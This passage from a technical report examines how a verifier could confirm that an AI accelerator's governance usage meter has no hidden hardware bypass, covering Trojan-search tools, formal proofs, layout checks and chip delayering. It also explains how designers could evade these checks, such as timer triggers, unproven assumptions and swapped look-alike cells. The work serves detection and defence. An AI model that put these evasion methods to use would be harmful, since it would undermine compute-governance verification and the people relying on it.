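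FANCI finds the bypass in the toy meter only because it checks every wire inside the design. When the pattern arrives, a comparator sets a stored "stopped" bit, and the counter advances only if a matrix operation has finished and that bit is off. The gate that enforces this condition has two inputs with control values of one half, like thousands of others on the chip, and only the comparator looks unusual.

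The program combines the control values for each wire into a score, such as their mean or median, and flags wires that score below a threshold. Waksman tried four scoring methods on 18 Trust-Hub circuits, and all four flagged at least one wire of every backdoor. False alarms made up about 8 per cent of the wires in the smallest group of circuits and less than 1 per cent in the others. Most runs took between a few minutes and an hour.

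He also tried FANCI on a processor core with no backdoor. The core had 56 modules, averaging about 1,900 wires each, and the two scoring methods he used produced no false alarms in the 54 modules he analysed. The two largest modules would have taken an estimated 3,000 to 10,000 hours on one core of a laptop. He considers this manageable for a company with many computers, since the work is easy to divide.

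An engineer has to examine each flagged wire. If the meter and its surroundings had 100,000 wires, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would leave 1,000 to examine, which seems feasible. At the same rate, ten million wires would leave 100,000. That second estimate may be too pessimistic, because the total number of false alarms in Waksman's tests stayed roughly constant as the circuits grew, but all of those circuits were far smaller than an accelerator.

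Some legitimate circuits look just like triggers. Waksman's examples include the highest bit of a large counter, which changes only when all the bits below it are 1, and a circuit that reacts to a rare arithmetic error. A governance meter is a large counter, so FANCI would probably flag parts of the meter even if it had no bypass. An experienced engineer should recognise these cases quickly. But if reviewers expect a few false alarms in the most sensitive part of the design, a dishonest designer could more easily pass off a real bypass as another one.

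VeriTrust, also from 2013, uses tests again but looks for something broader than two identical wires. Hu and colleagues describe the technique as don't-care analysis. In outline, the software treats any combination of signals that never occurred in the tests as unimportant, then checks whether the circuit still needs each of its inputs. In tests of the toy meter, the "stopped" bit is never on. If the software ignores the cases where it is on, the counter no longer needs the bit, so the bit becomes suspect.

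### How the searches fare against opponents

FANCI faced a harder test in a 2013 contest at New York University. Teams from the United States, Europe and Asia designed backdoors to defeat it, and its developers had to find them under tight time limits. Waksman describes seven backdoors from the three most successful teams, of which FANCI exposed four. Two of the others were active so often that they weren't hidden in the sense FANCI measures. The last was in a design so oddly structured that he thinks any engineer who looked at it would have known something was wrong.

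Waksman, who helped develop the tool, considers this a good result because FANCI caught all the highly stealthy attacks and ordinary testing should catch a backdoor that is often active. Relying on both is reasonable for a company checking a supplier's block, but a verifier would have to do the ordinary testing itself, for example by running jobs of known size.

Researchers have since found several ways to evade the search methods, and newer methods can detect some of them. Sturton and colleagues showed in 2011 that a malicious circuit could evade unused-circuit identification, and FANCI detects the circuits they used. Later researchers designed Trojans that evaded FANCI and VeriTrust, and Hu and colleagues mention an extended search that attaches tags to signals and can identify such Trojans. Others then hid Trojans in behaviour that a specification leaves undefined or that a circuit never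 shows in normal use.

Hu and colleagues (2023) propose a method partly in response to that last group. Their software converts a design into small lookup tables and runs tests to find tables whose output hardly ever changes, or combinations of inputs that never occur during the tests. It then generates statements about these oddities, such as that a certain combination is impossible, and checks them with a formal proof tool. A false statement can reveal the trigger. They report that the method detects Trust-Hub Trojans and the newer type. A verifier can also use it to find accidental flaws that appear only under rare conditions, which it detects just as well as deliberate ones.

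They add that Trojans can hide in undefined behaviour only if the specification has gaps. A verifier could therefore require the meter's specification to define what happens for every input, including inputs that no program should send. This would be impractical for a whole accelerator but reasonable for a counter.

All these searches use public methods, so a dishonest designer can run them on its own files and revise the bypass until none of them flags it. Waksman anticipated this and wanted FANCI to work even against attackers who knew exactly how it operated. FANCI samples at random, so nobody can predict which settings it will try, but a designer doesn't need to predict them if it finds a circuit that passes reliably. A clean result therefore does more to rule out a bypass by a careless designer or a malicious employee acting alone than one by a company that prepared for the audit. Auditors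 could improve their chances by also using tools that they have never published.

### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can read RTL much faster than engineers can, and they can read it alongside the specification and other documents. That would help reviewers check, for example, whether the code counts 8-bit operations as documented, which a search for rarely used circuits can't show. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the work so far. Researchers have used models to list what needs protection on a chip, suggest likely attacks, write tests and generate statements for formal proof tools to check. Some combine a model with conventional analysis software, which checks the model's suggestions or supplies it with evidence.

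Most of the measured progress in the survey is in finding and repairing mistakes. In one example, a group of prompted models proposed repairs for a set of security bugs and did better than earlier automatic repair tools. The survey gives no figures for how often models detect deliberately hidden circuits. It also warns that models make things up, so engineers should accept their conclusions only when simulation or proof supports them.

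The survey includes a case study of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an AI accelerator with an open-source design. The researchers concentrated on one module, which forwards configuration requests to other parts of the accelerator. Their automated system identified the signals worth protecting, compared the module with a public catalogue of common weaknesses, and suggested that the module might forward requests without checking who had sent them. The system then wrote tests and ran them in simulation, sending 31 requests. Thirty reached other parts of the accelerator, and the system flagged each as a security violation. The remaining request was for an address with nothing assigned to it.

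All 30 violations came from the same missing check, so 30 out of 31 isn't a detection rate. The researchers add that the module may be safe in a complete chip if something else filters the requests first. The system found and confirmed a simple weakness in a public design, which is useful, but nobody had tried to hide it.

An auditor could ask a model the same kind of question about the toy meter, such as whether a request from an ordinary program can reach the counter's registers. If the model finds a way, a simulation will show whether it is right, so a false alarm wastes some time but does little harm. If the model finds nothing, there is no comparable way to check its answer. Estimating its reliability better would require testing it on accelerator designs with carefully hidden bypasses and recording how many it finds. These tests would have to be repeated regularly because models change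 so quickly.

A verifier auditing a TPU would also want to use a model from a company other than Google. The verifier would have to run it inside the reading room, on computers that both sides accepted, because few designers would agree to send their RTL to a competitor's cloud service.

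## Formal proof that nothing goes round the meter

Formal verification can give a stronger result than a human review or an automated search. It uses software to prove that a stated property of the RTL holds for every possible input and in every reachable state. If the property is false, the software can usually produce a counterexample, which is a series of inputs that breaks it. Chip companies already use such proofs, especially for arithmetic circuits. Intel took them up more seriously after an error in the Pentium's division circuit led to a costly recall in 1994.

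A circuit's state is the contents of all its registers. The RTL determines the next state from the current state and the inputs, so each test checks only one path from state to state. A proof tool instead turns the circuit and the property into one large logical formula. A program called a solver works out whether any combination of 0s and 1s could satisfy the circuit's rules and still violate the property.

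The solver can derive the toy bypass's secret pattern from the circuit almost immediately, without guessing, because the comparator outputs 1 only when each of its 64 input bits has one particular value. The counterexample would then contain the pattern.

### Writing the rule down

The toy meter's main property is that whenever the matrix unit completes an operation, the counter advances by the declared amount, and at all other times it stays the same. Let C(t) be the counter's total at clock tick t, and let d(t) be 1 if the matrix unit completes an operation in that tick and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for every tick t:

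C(t + 1) = C(t) + d(t)

If the agreed rule gives each number format its own weight, the property becomes C(t + 1) = C(t) + w(f) × d(t), where w(f) is the weight for format f. If the weight is 1 for a 16-bit operation and 2 for an 8-bit one, a counter that advances by only 1 for each 8-bit operation would fail the proof, even though it has no trigger.

Even a property this short can hide a mistake. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion operations, which takes 4.3 seconds at one operation per tick and a billion ticks a second. Addition in hardware wraps round in the same way, so a carelessly written property would hold for a counter that loses its total every 4.3 seconds. A 64-bit counter would take about 585 years to return to zero at the same rate.

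The formula also takes d(t) on trust. A verifier would need at least three more properties to connect the counter to the work the chip does and to the report it signs:

- No result leaves the matrix unit without d being 1.
- Each time d is 1, the matrix unit has multiplied one pair of blocks and no more.
- The total in the signed report is the counter's total at the time of signing.

### Bounded checks and induction

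Bounded model checking examines a circuit for a fixed number of ticks. The software makes a copy of the circuit's logic for each tick, connects each copy's registers to the next copy, and puts the first copy in the state that follows a restart. The solver looks for inputs that break the property at any tick. If no inputs break it in 50 ticks, the property can't fail within 50 ticks of a restart. The toy pattern would need only two or three ticks to show its effect.

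A time trigger is much harder to catch this way. *Bomberman*, a study of such circuits, calls them "ticking timebomb" triggers because they come closer to activating the longer the chip runs. The 40-bit timer goes off after 1.1 trillion ticks, or 18 minutes, and a bounded check of 5,000 ticks would cover only the first five microseconds. Large designs allow even fewer ticks. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (Ganesan and Nuthakki, 2019) cites a study in which 24 hours of checking covered about 30 ticks of a large multicore chip.

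A much shorter delay can defeat a bounded check. In *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018) used a commercial tool on a Trust-Hub Trojan that reacts to four particular inputs in the right order. The tool found the Trojan easily, but missed it after they delayed its action by about a million ticks, roughly a millisecond at one gigahertz. Other researchers had suggested resetting the chip before the checked number of ticks ran out. That didn't help here, because the modified Trojan's registers kept their contents through a reset.

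Proof by induction removes the time limit. The software first proves that the property holds after a restart. It then proves that whenever the property holds, it still holds one tick later, whatever the inputs. Together, these steps prove that the property holds at every tick after the restart.

For the toy meter, the solver can begin the second step with any values in the registers, including a 40-bit timer with one tick left, so it finds the missed count after one tick instead of a trillion. Ganesan and Nuthakki similarly use an arbitrary starting state. Their example is a 128-bit counter, which would take about 10²² years to run out at one gigahertz.

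The drawback is that some starting states could never occur. Ganesan and Nuthakki describe a memory that stores a check bit with every word. If the solver starts with a check bit that doesn't match its word, it will report an error that the working circuit could never make. Engineers exclude such states with an invariant, a statement about which states can occur, and prove the invariant too.

Suppose an honest version of the toy meter has a test-mode bit that stops the counter during factory tests. The solver would start with the bit on and report a missed count. The designer could add the invariant that the bit is always off in ordinary use, and the proof would succeed if nothing in the RTL could turn it on. A dishonest designer couldn't use a similar invariant to excuse the toy bypass's "stopped" bit, because the secret pattern turns that bit on and the proof of the invariant would fail.

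An assumption is more dangerous, because the software accepts it without proof. Assuming that the factory has blown the fuse that closes test mode would be reasonable if somebody checks the fuse on the delivered chips. But if the designer also listed the assumption that one particular 64-bit number never arrives, the toy bypass would pass verification. The verifier therefore has to read every assumption and confirm it by some other means.

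### Tracing what can influence the count

A bypass is sometimes easier to describe as a forbidden connection than as a wrong total on the meter. An information-flow property states that one part of a circuit must not influence another. Engineers often check this by attaching a label to some data and following it through the gates. They mostly use the method to show that a secret key can't leak, but it can also show that untrusted data can't alter something important.

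For the toy meter, one such property is that the numbers being multiplied don't affect the counter. The toy bypass violates this property because it lets incoming data stop the count. Another property is that nothing outside the matrix unit depends on the numbers inside it while d is 0. If this property holds, no debugging port or undocumented instruction can extract a result before the meter has registered an operation.

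Nahiyan and colleagues check information flow with software that factories use to generate tests for manufacturing defects. The software treats a wire as stuck at 0 and then as stuck at 1, and looks for inputs that would make each defect visible at a register. If it finds inputs for both, information can flow from the wire to the register. The method repeats the search from that register to follow the flow further. It can also work backwards from a protected register to find everything that can influence it.

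The method detected the Trojans in all 18 circuits it was tested on, most of which came from Trust-Hub. Twelve of the Trojans leaked a key, and six altered something they shouldn't have been able to influence. Detection took between 0.4 seconds and about six minutes per circuit. The Trojan with the million-tick delay took 364.5 seconds, compared with 362.9 for the original, because the search follows connections and doesn't wait for a timer.

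One of the six is fairly similar to a tampered meter. In a small processor, only the program counter should determine the address of the next instruction. The method worked backwards from the address register, found a second counter that could change the address, and showed that this counter did so when it reached 100. The same method could reveal an undeclared influence on a governance counter.

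These results don't prove that no Trojan exists. The software may stop before it resolves a difficult path and so miss a connection, although Nahiyan and colleagues think an attacker would gain little from connections that deep. The engineer also has to decide which influences are authorised. In the toy meter, d depends on the instructions the chip receives, so a Trojan in the logic that produces d would affect the counter through an authorised path. Nahiyan and colleagues deal with leaks along authorised paths by looking for ones that pass through unusually few gates, which is a sensible clue but not a guarantee.

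Older ways of checking information flow have their own problems. One checks whether an output can ever equal a secret bit or its inverse, and it gave Nahiyan and colleagues a false alarm on a textbook circuit where the secret bit and the output weren't connected. Labels cause trouble in factory test mode, which links a chip's registers into long chains, so a label on one register spreads to the others. A commercial tool also missed two Trojans because the researchers, acting as a customer, didn't know which internal registers to check. A verifier would have less trouble there, because it knows that the counter needs protecting.

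### Comparing a design with itself

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, look for Trojans without a trusted design or a list of properties. They assume that the accelerator is non-interfering, so its result for one input doesn't depend on any earlier or later input. An encryption circuit, for example, should encrypt a message the same way whether it is the first or the millionth. Many triggers have to remember something about the past, such as how many messages have gone by, and that memory makes the results depend on earlier inputs.

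The method has five steps:

1. The software makes two copies of the RTL and gives both the same inputs.
2. Each copy starts in an arbitrary state. One may therefore contain a triggered Trojan and the other a dormant one, although nobody knows what the trigger is.
3. The software identifies the registers and outputs that the inputs can affect within one tick, and tries to prove that they end up equal in both copies. It then takes these as equal and does the same for the registers and outputs one tick further on, until it finds no new ones.
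4. If a proof fails, the solver shows which registers can differ, and an engineer examines them.
5. If every proof succeeds, the software lists any registers and outputs that the inputs never reach, because a Trojan with its own timer could be among them.

Duque Antón and colleagues prove that checking one tick at a time gives the same guarantee as checking the whole sequence at once, so each proof stays small however long the trigger sequence is.

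The researchers applied the method to 28 Trust-Hub circuits, 25 for AES encryption and three for RSA, and it detected the Trojan in every one. The proof failed at the first tick for 23 of them and at later ticks for four more. In one of those four, a timer that started at reset eventually flipped the last bit of the encrypted output. They found the remaining Trojan among the registers that the inputs never reach. Each proof took one to three seconds and less than a gigabyte of memory on a desktop computer. The versions without Trojans all passed after the researchers had dealt with two false alarms on the RSA circuits.

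These results are stronger than those of the heuristic searches because a successful proof rules out every trigger of the relevant type, including triggers nobody has thought of. But that type includes only Trojans that depend on the past, so the researchers left out three Trust-Hub circuits whose Trojans respond only to the current input.

### Whether a meter fits the assumption

A meter violates the assumption because its total depends on every earlier operation. If one copy of the toy meter starts at 5 and the other at 9, their totals will differ after any input, and the solver will report a harmless difference.

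Duque Antón and colleagues allow exceptions. If an engineer decides that a register legitimately depends on the past, the software can assume that the register starts with the same value in both copies. For the toy meter, both copies would start with the same total, and the solver would search for a way to make the totals diverge. It would find one by starting with the "stopped" bit on in only one copy and running a matrix operation. The method detected the Trojan in one circuit with more complicated control logic, a serial port, after three false alarms.

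Each exception can also introduce an error. An accelerator has many registers that legitimately hold state from earlier operations, such as settings and queues of waiting instructions. If an engineer mistook the "stopped" bit for a harmless setting and assumed it was equal in both copies, the proof would succeed despite the toy bypass.

Comparing the two copies can also miss a bypass that is always active. If the counter always misses half of the 8-bit operations, it misses them in both copies and their totals stay equal. The totals also stay equal if a circuit skips one operation whenever the pattern arrives but stores nothing. Both bypasses would violate the property with declared weights, and running a job of known size would expose the permanent undercount.

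Some Trojans that are always active may still be detectable. Duque Antón and colleagues list the Trust-Hub circuit AES-T100 as triggered by a sequence of inputs, whereas Nahiyan and colleagues describe it as always on. If it is always on, the two-copy method probably caught it because the Trojan disguises the stolen key with a random-number generator, which can be in a different state in each copy. A permanent undercount doesn't need any stored state that could differ between the copies.

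Ganesan and Nuthakki found a related gap in an earlier two-copy method for processors. That method started both copies with matching register contents, so a Trojan that activated when all the registers held the same value would activate in both. Their own method uses a single processor, which runs each instruction twice with separate registers and compares the results. It detected all 156 simulated Trojans in a simple processor and all 195 in a more complex one. When the same kind of check started from a fixed state, it found 15 per cent of the Trojans in the simple processor and 9 per cent in the complex one. Their method isn't meant to catch an instruction that always gives the same wrong result.

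*G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2023) deals with memory more directly. It compares what a design does after two different histories that leave the same contents in its relevant registers, meaning those that may legitimately affect a result. If the next inputs are the same, the results should be too. For the toy meter, the only relevant register would be the total. A history with the secret pattern and one without it could reach the same total, but the next matrix operation would advance the counter in only one case. A separate check compares individual operations with their specification, so it should also catch a permanent undercount.

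*G-QED for Pre-Silicon Verification* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and Fadiheh) reports results on 44 processor cores and accelerators. In an industrial case study, G-QED cut the checking work from 370 person-days to 21 and found serious errors that the company's usual process had missed. These were ordinary mistakes, so the study is weaker evidence that G-QED would find a bypass somebody has tried to hide. According to the paper, the method requires a design that has well-defined actions, lets engineers observe its main registers and can sit idle. A small meter that only counts, reports and waits could meet those conditions.

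More recent work is closer to AI hardware in some respects, but it doesn't deal with governance meters. Several of the researchers behind the golden-free method contributed to *Security Risks in AI Accelerators* (Ali, Deutschmann and colleagues, 2025), which uses formal verification to look for weaknesses in RTL that could allow model theft. *Hardware Trojans detection through automatic properties extraction and formal verification* (2025) proposes a way to generate the properties automatically for large designs that have no golden reference. In *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification*, Appold (2026) claims to give a complete set of properties for detecting Trojans that alter a processor's program counter. This is a promising precedent because the program counter, like the toy meter, is one register with a clear rule about how it may change.

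### Proofs that the designer supplies

A verifier could ask the designer to find the proof, which is the hardest part of the work. In proof-carrying hardware, an approach adapted from 1990s software research, the supplier delivers the RTL with a machine-readable proof that the design has certain properties, and the verifier runs a program to check the proof. Finding a proof can take months because engineers have to discover the right invariants, but checking one is routine because the program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps.

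The approach suits cases where the verifier distrusts the designer. If the toy meter contains the bypass, the main property is false and no valid proof of it exists. A dishonest designer could send a long, confusing proof, but a correct checker would reject it. An honest designer would also benefit, because the proof could show that there is no bypass, at least in the part of the chip it covers.

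The checker needs to read the RTL as well as the proof, because otherwise the proof might be about a different circuit. The designer could still keep most of its secrets if the verifier ran its checker in a reading room and took away only the result, the properties and the assumptions. In principle, cryptography could let a checker confirm a proof about a design it can't read, but this would take far more computing.

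The verifier should write the properties itself or at least agree to them, because a valid proof of a weak property is of little use. An early scheme that Jin, Yang and Makris published in 2013 shows the problem. It gives every signal in an encryption circuit a sensitivity rating, with high ratings for the key and anything that reveals it. Certain operations lower the rating, and the supplier has to prove that the ratings at the outputs are zero. The AES-T100 Trojan mixes the key with random-looking numbers before leaking it. Nahiyan and colleagues found that the scheme counts this mixing as protection and lowers the rating to zero, so the Trojan would pass. The proof would be valid, but an attacker who knew the random-looking numbers could still recover the key.

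### How large a design a proof can cover

The amount of work can grow very quickly with the size of the design, because each extra register doubles the number of possible states. A solver doesn't examine the states one at a time, so a proof can sometimes be feasible even when there are very many of them. But Popryho and colleagues list the growth in states among the main reasons that formal proofs take so much work on industrial designs. The table compares some published results with the toy meter and the H100. It converts transistors to gates at four transistors per gate, which is only a rough guide, partly because much of a chip is memory.

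| Design | Approximate gates | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy meter's counter | Hundreds | None; simple enough for induction |
| One of Petrie's security blocks | Up to 10,000 | None; small by current standards |
| Designs that suit G-QED | Up to 500,000 | Thorough for about 100 ticks |
| NVDLA, large version | 16 million | Whole design timed out after 12 hours; errors found in parts |
| Largest design in the 2021 study | Over 200 million | One error found in a C version |
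| NVIDIA H100 | 20 billion | No published proof of the whole chip |

In a presentation, Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues leave two limits of G-QED for future work: designs with millions of gates, and errors that take a trillion ticks to appear. The 40-bit timer takes about a trillion ticks, so a verifier would need induction, or another method that starts from an arbitrary state, to rule out such a timer in the meter.

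The figures for NVDLA and the largest design come from Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*. They used an older method than G-QED that applies to non-interfering accelerators. After splitting NVDLA into 89 parts, they detected errors in just over a minute on average. They also proved that, under their formal model, a full check of the parts must reveal any error in the accelerator.

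Completing all the checks was much harder than finding errors. On the large version of NVDLA, the more demanding check, which compares two batches of inputs, could be applied to 46 of the 89 parts, and the software finished it for only 21 of those. The researchers also translated NVDLA by hand from its hardware description language into C. The translation doesn't preserve how operations overlap in time, so it might lose a bypass that relies on two events coinciding. The researchers leave security uses and direct work on RTL for later research.

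These results suggest that a proof about a complete accelerator is well out of reach, though a proof about the counter alone should be easy. But the counter proof would be correct even if half of the matrix units had no connection to the counter, so the verifier has to work out how much of the surrounding chip the proof must cover.

The toy matrix unit performs 4,096 multiplications in one step. At roughly 1,000 gates per multiplier, the multipliers alone need about four million gates, which is already too many for G-QED. But the property that no result leaves uncounted doesn't depend on what the multipliers calculate, so engineers can replace each one with an empty box that may output any number. This only adds possible behaviour, so a proof that succeeds with the boxes also holds for the real multipliers. The replacement may cause false alarms, and it doesn't help prove that each count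 corresponds to one multiplication, which needs a separate proof about the arithmetic.

If results can leave the matrix unit through hundreds of connections, the proof has to cover all of them. A designer can make the proof much easier by putting the meter in a small block that all results must pass through.

### What a valid proof can miss

A proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down. Popryho and colleagues note that writing and maintaining a complete set takes considerable effort. Bhensdadiya, Patel and Jain, in *Formal Verification Framework for Hardware Accelerator Designs*, write from experience at Intel that accelerators lack precise specifications and come in many configurations, which makes it harder to decide what to prove. This is easier for a meter because its purpose fits in a few sentences. The verifier can also test its list of properties the way it tests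 auditors, by planting bypasses and checking that each one makes at least one property fail.

Language models may reduce the effort, although *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* notes that one group found off-the-shelf models too limited and trained its own. A model can safely suggest invariants, because the software will fail to prove a false one. A suggested property needs more care, because it could be true and easy to prove but too weak to rule out a bypass.

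Proofs can also mislead because they assume that logically impossible combinations of signals never occur. Hu and colleagues describe Trojans triggered by a combination that the circuit can never produce in normal operation, such as two signals that are never both 1. A proof tool would correctly show that the combination can't occur and that the Trojan does nothing. But running a chip too fast can make signals arrive late, and researchers have activated such Trojans this way. This matters when the chip's designer also operates it, because an operator normally controls the clock speed. Proving the meter's properties from every possible starting state, without invariants, would cover impossible combinations stored in registers, but not a timing fault in the counter's own gates.

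The verifier also has to trust some software. Nahiyan and colleagues assume that the design tools are honest, which is reasonable for a company that bought them but less so for a state that suspects their makers. Running two unrelated proof tools would help. Many solvers can also output a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check, so the verifier would only have to trust that program. To extend the result from the RTL to the netlist, the verifier also needs a proof that the two behave identically.

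RTL doesn't include voltages, temperatures or the shapes of wires, so a proof about it can't exclude an analogue trigger or a later change to the layout.

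## Checking that the silicon matches the reviewed design

Suppose the verifier has read the toy meter's RTL, searched it with software and proved that nothing in it can stop the counter. The foundry works from the layout and may never see the RTL, and the data centre runs on finished chips. The verifier must therefore still check that the layout matches the RTL and that the chips match the layout. The first check compares computer files. The second needs a laboratory and gets harder with each new generation of chips.

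### From RTL to layout

Engineers use equivalence checking to compare RTL with a netlist. The software pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. A solver looks for a combination of inputs and register contents that would make the two registers in a pair differ on the next tick. If it finds none for any pair, the two designs will always behave identically as long as they start in the same state. Each comparison covers only the gates between one set of registers and the next, so the method can handle much larger designs than a proof about how a meter behaves over time.

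If an engineer had added the toy bypass to the netlist by hand, this check would fail in two places. The netlist would have a register for the "stopped" bit that matched nothing in the RTL, and the counter's next value would depend on that bit in the netlist but not in the RTL.

Honest designs also produce mismatches, because conversion software merges duplicate registers, moves others to improve speed, and links registers into chains for factory tests. Designers therefore give the checker a list of expected changes, and they may also set it to assume that test mode is off or to skip certain registers. The verifier has to investigate each of these entries and settings, because a dishonest designer could include the "stopped" bit among the skipped registers. Some licensed blocks arrive only as finished layouts, with no RTL to compare. The checker doesn't examine their contents, so the verifier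 needs the supplier's own files to do so.

Another program compares the netlist with the layout. It recognises a transistor wherever certain shapes overlap, follows the wires between transistors, and works out the resulting netlist. Chip companies routinely run this comparison, called layout versus schematic, before manufacture, because a faulty set of masks for a leading chip can cost millions of dollars. A verifier can repeat the comparison, but will also need the internal layouts of the standard cells, the ready-made gates that make up nearly all digital logic, which the foundry or another supplier usually keeps confidential. Without them, the program can confirm that a cell with the right name is in the right place, but not that its transistors work as that kind of cell should.

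The verifier could instead re-run the designer's whole process from RTL to layout and check whether it produces the same file. An exact match would be easy to interpret, but the work would cost about $720,000 a month, before software licences, if it occupied 20,000 processor cores at five cents per core-hour.

The result may not be repeatable either. Layout software looks for a good arrangement of gates because finding the best one would take too long. The arrangement it produces can depend on the software version, a random starting number or the order in which processors finish their work. Engineers also make late repairs by hand. Moving one gate shifts the wires around it, so two layouts of the same design can differ almost everywhere even if nobody has tampered with either. The verifier can therefore infer very little from a mismatch.

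Equivalence checking tolerates such differences. It also protects better than a re-run against corrupted design software, which would add the same backdoor again. A checker from a different company would probably detect the extra gates.

The verifier then has to confirm that the foundry received the reviewed layout. The foundry could compute a digest of its file for the verifier to compare with the digest of the reviewed one. But the verifier still has to examine the chip, for two reasons. The foundry adjusts the shapes so that they print accurately and fills empty areas with unconnected metal, so the masks never match the file exactly. And a digest from the foundry is weak evidence if a suspected state controls both the designer and the foundry.

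### Taking a chip apart

The most detailed way to look is delayering, which destroys the chip. A scanning electron microscope can resolve details of a few nanometres, but electrons don't travel far into solid material, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) explains. The microscope therefore shows only the surface, and an inspector has to expose each layer in turn:

1. The inspector removes the die from its package.
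2. Working from the front, the inspector polishes or etches away material until the top layer of wires is exposed. The alternative is to grind away the silicon on the back until the transistors appear.
3. The microscope scans the exposed surface and takes thousands of overlapping images.
4. Software joins the images into a map of the layer and lines the map up with the layout.
5. The software compares the two, cell by cell or wire by wire, and flags any differences for an engineer to examine.
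6. The inspector removes the layer and repeats the process on the next one.

The polishing has to be extremely even. Removing a 50-nanometre layer from a die 28 millimetres wide is like levelling a 100-metre field to within a fifth of a millimetre. Some layers are also harder to image than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wires, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

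An H100 die has an area of 814 square millimetres. At one pixel for every 5 nanometres, each layer would need 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded ten million pixels a second would take 38 days per layer, and more than a year for a dozen layers. A verifier with a dozen identical chips could save time by stripping each one down to a different layer and imaging them all in parallel. It could save far more by concentrating on the meter and the root of trust. If they fitted into one square millimetre, the same microscope could image each layer in just over an hour, although the verifier would also have to trace the wires that connect them to the rest of the chip.

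### The Bochum experiment

The most informative public test of this approach is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Endres Puschner and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and other institutions. They had the design files and finished chips for the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre process generations. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, and the H100's process belongs to the 5-nanometre family.

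According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers altered the design files because they couldn't add Trojans to finished chips. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made small changes to the files, and his colleagues compared the chips with the altered files without knowing what he had changed or where. They took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, and used software to compare the cells one at a time. Dirt was a serious problem, and on the 28-nanometre chip one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

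The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The three changes it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

In 24 of the 40 changes, Moos swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, give the results for these swaps and compare them with a newer method of their own, which they ran on the same images:

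| Process | Swaps planted | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 team therefore found all 16 other changes. Some of these seem to have involved filler cells, which only fill gaps in a layout.

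Puschner described the results as grounds for "cautious optimism", which seems fair. But with only six swaps per generation, finding three is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. False alarms also matter more on a larger chip. At one for every 3,000 cells, there would be nearly seven million on a chip with 20 billion gates, but only about eight on a meter with 25,000.

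Both studies assume that the design was free of backdoors when it left the design company, and Dorschel and colleagues say so explicitly. A chip with the toy bypass in its layout would therefore pass. The method is still useful against a dishonest designer who sends the foundry a second layout, because the images would show the extra cells no matter who added them.

Images of the lowest layers also may not show changes to the wires higher up. If someone disconnected half of the matrix units from the toy counter by altering only those wires, all the cells would still look right. The verifier would have to image the metal layers as well, or catch the undercount by running a job of known size.

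### Cells that look alike

Poor images might have caused the three misses, in which case a better microscope would help. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum were hopeful that better imaging would help, and mentioned microscopes designed for chips, a clean room and machine learning. Dorschel and colleagues investigated whether the cells themselves were part of the problem.

They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, the small metal plugs that connect layers and appear as bright dots in the images. For each type, they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared cell types that have the same width but different functions.

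All four generations had pairs of cells that were very hard to tell apart. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometre library was 97 per cent similar. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better images would reduce errors but wouldn't solve the problem, which they predict will get worse on more advanced processes. That prediction is plausible but not well tested, because they had only one library from each generation.

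To show what an attacker could do, researchers changed the layout of a small open-source processor so that any program had full privileges. This took three cell swaps in a 65-nanometre process and two in a 28-nanometre process. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, but judged from existing images of the same cells that an inspector would see nothing wrong.

A bypass would be harder to hide this way. Dorschel and colleagues say that a Trojan with its own trigger would need many more swaps, and that theirs would become obvious as soon as a program tried to use privileges it shouldn't have. Two swaps might make the toy counter permanently wrong, but jobs of known size would reveal that. Two swaps couldn't create a circuit that recognises a 64-bit pattern. The greater danger is a swap that reactivates something already in the reviewed design, such as a disabled test mode.

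Dorschel and colleagues avoided this problem by redesigning the 28-nanometre processor without the nine types of cell that made up the five identical pairs. The new version was only 0.013 per cent larger and used only 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker could still use the banned cells, but they would no longer match anything in the layout. A verifier could require a meter to be designed without these cells and check by searching its layout for them.

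The researchers' detection method found all 24 swaps from the original test. On the 65-nanometre chip, bright flaws in the images looked like vias and caused thousands of false alarms, so the researchers recommend using the method together with the older one. The whole analysis of the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of an engineer's time, but preparing and imaging the chip is harder.

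### Dopants and analogue circuits

A chip's behaviour depends on the shapes of its parts and on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the foundry implants to give regions of the silicon the right electrical properties. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing only the dopants in some transistors could sabotage a circuit, including a random number generator, without altering the wires or other visible shapes. In a governance chip, a weakened random number generator could make keys predictable and allow attestations to be forged.

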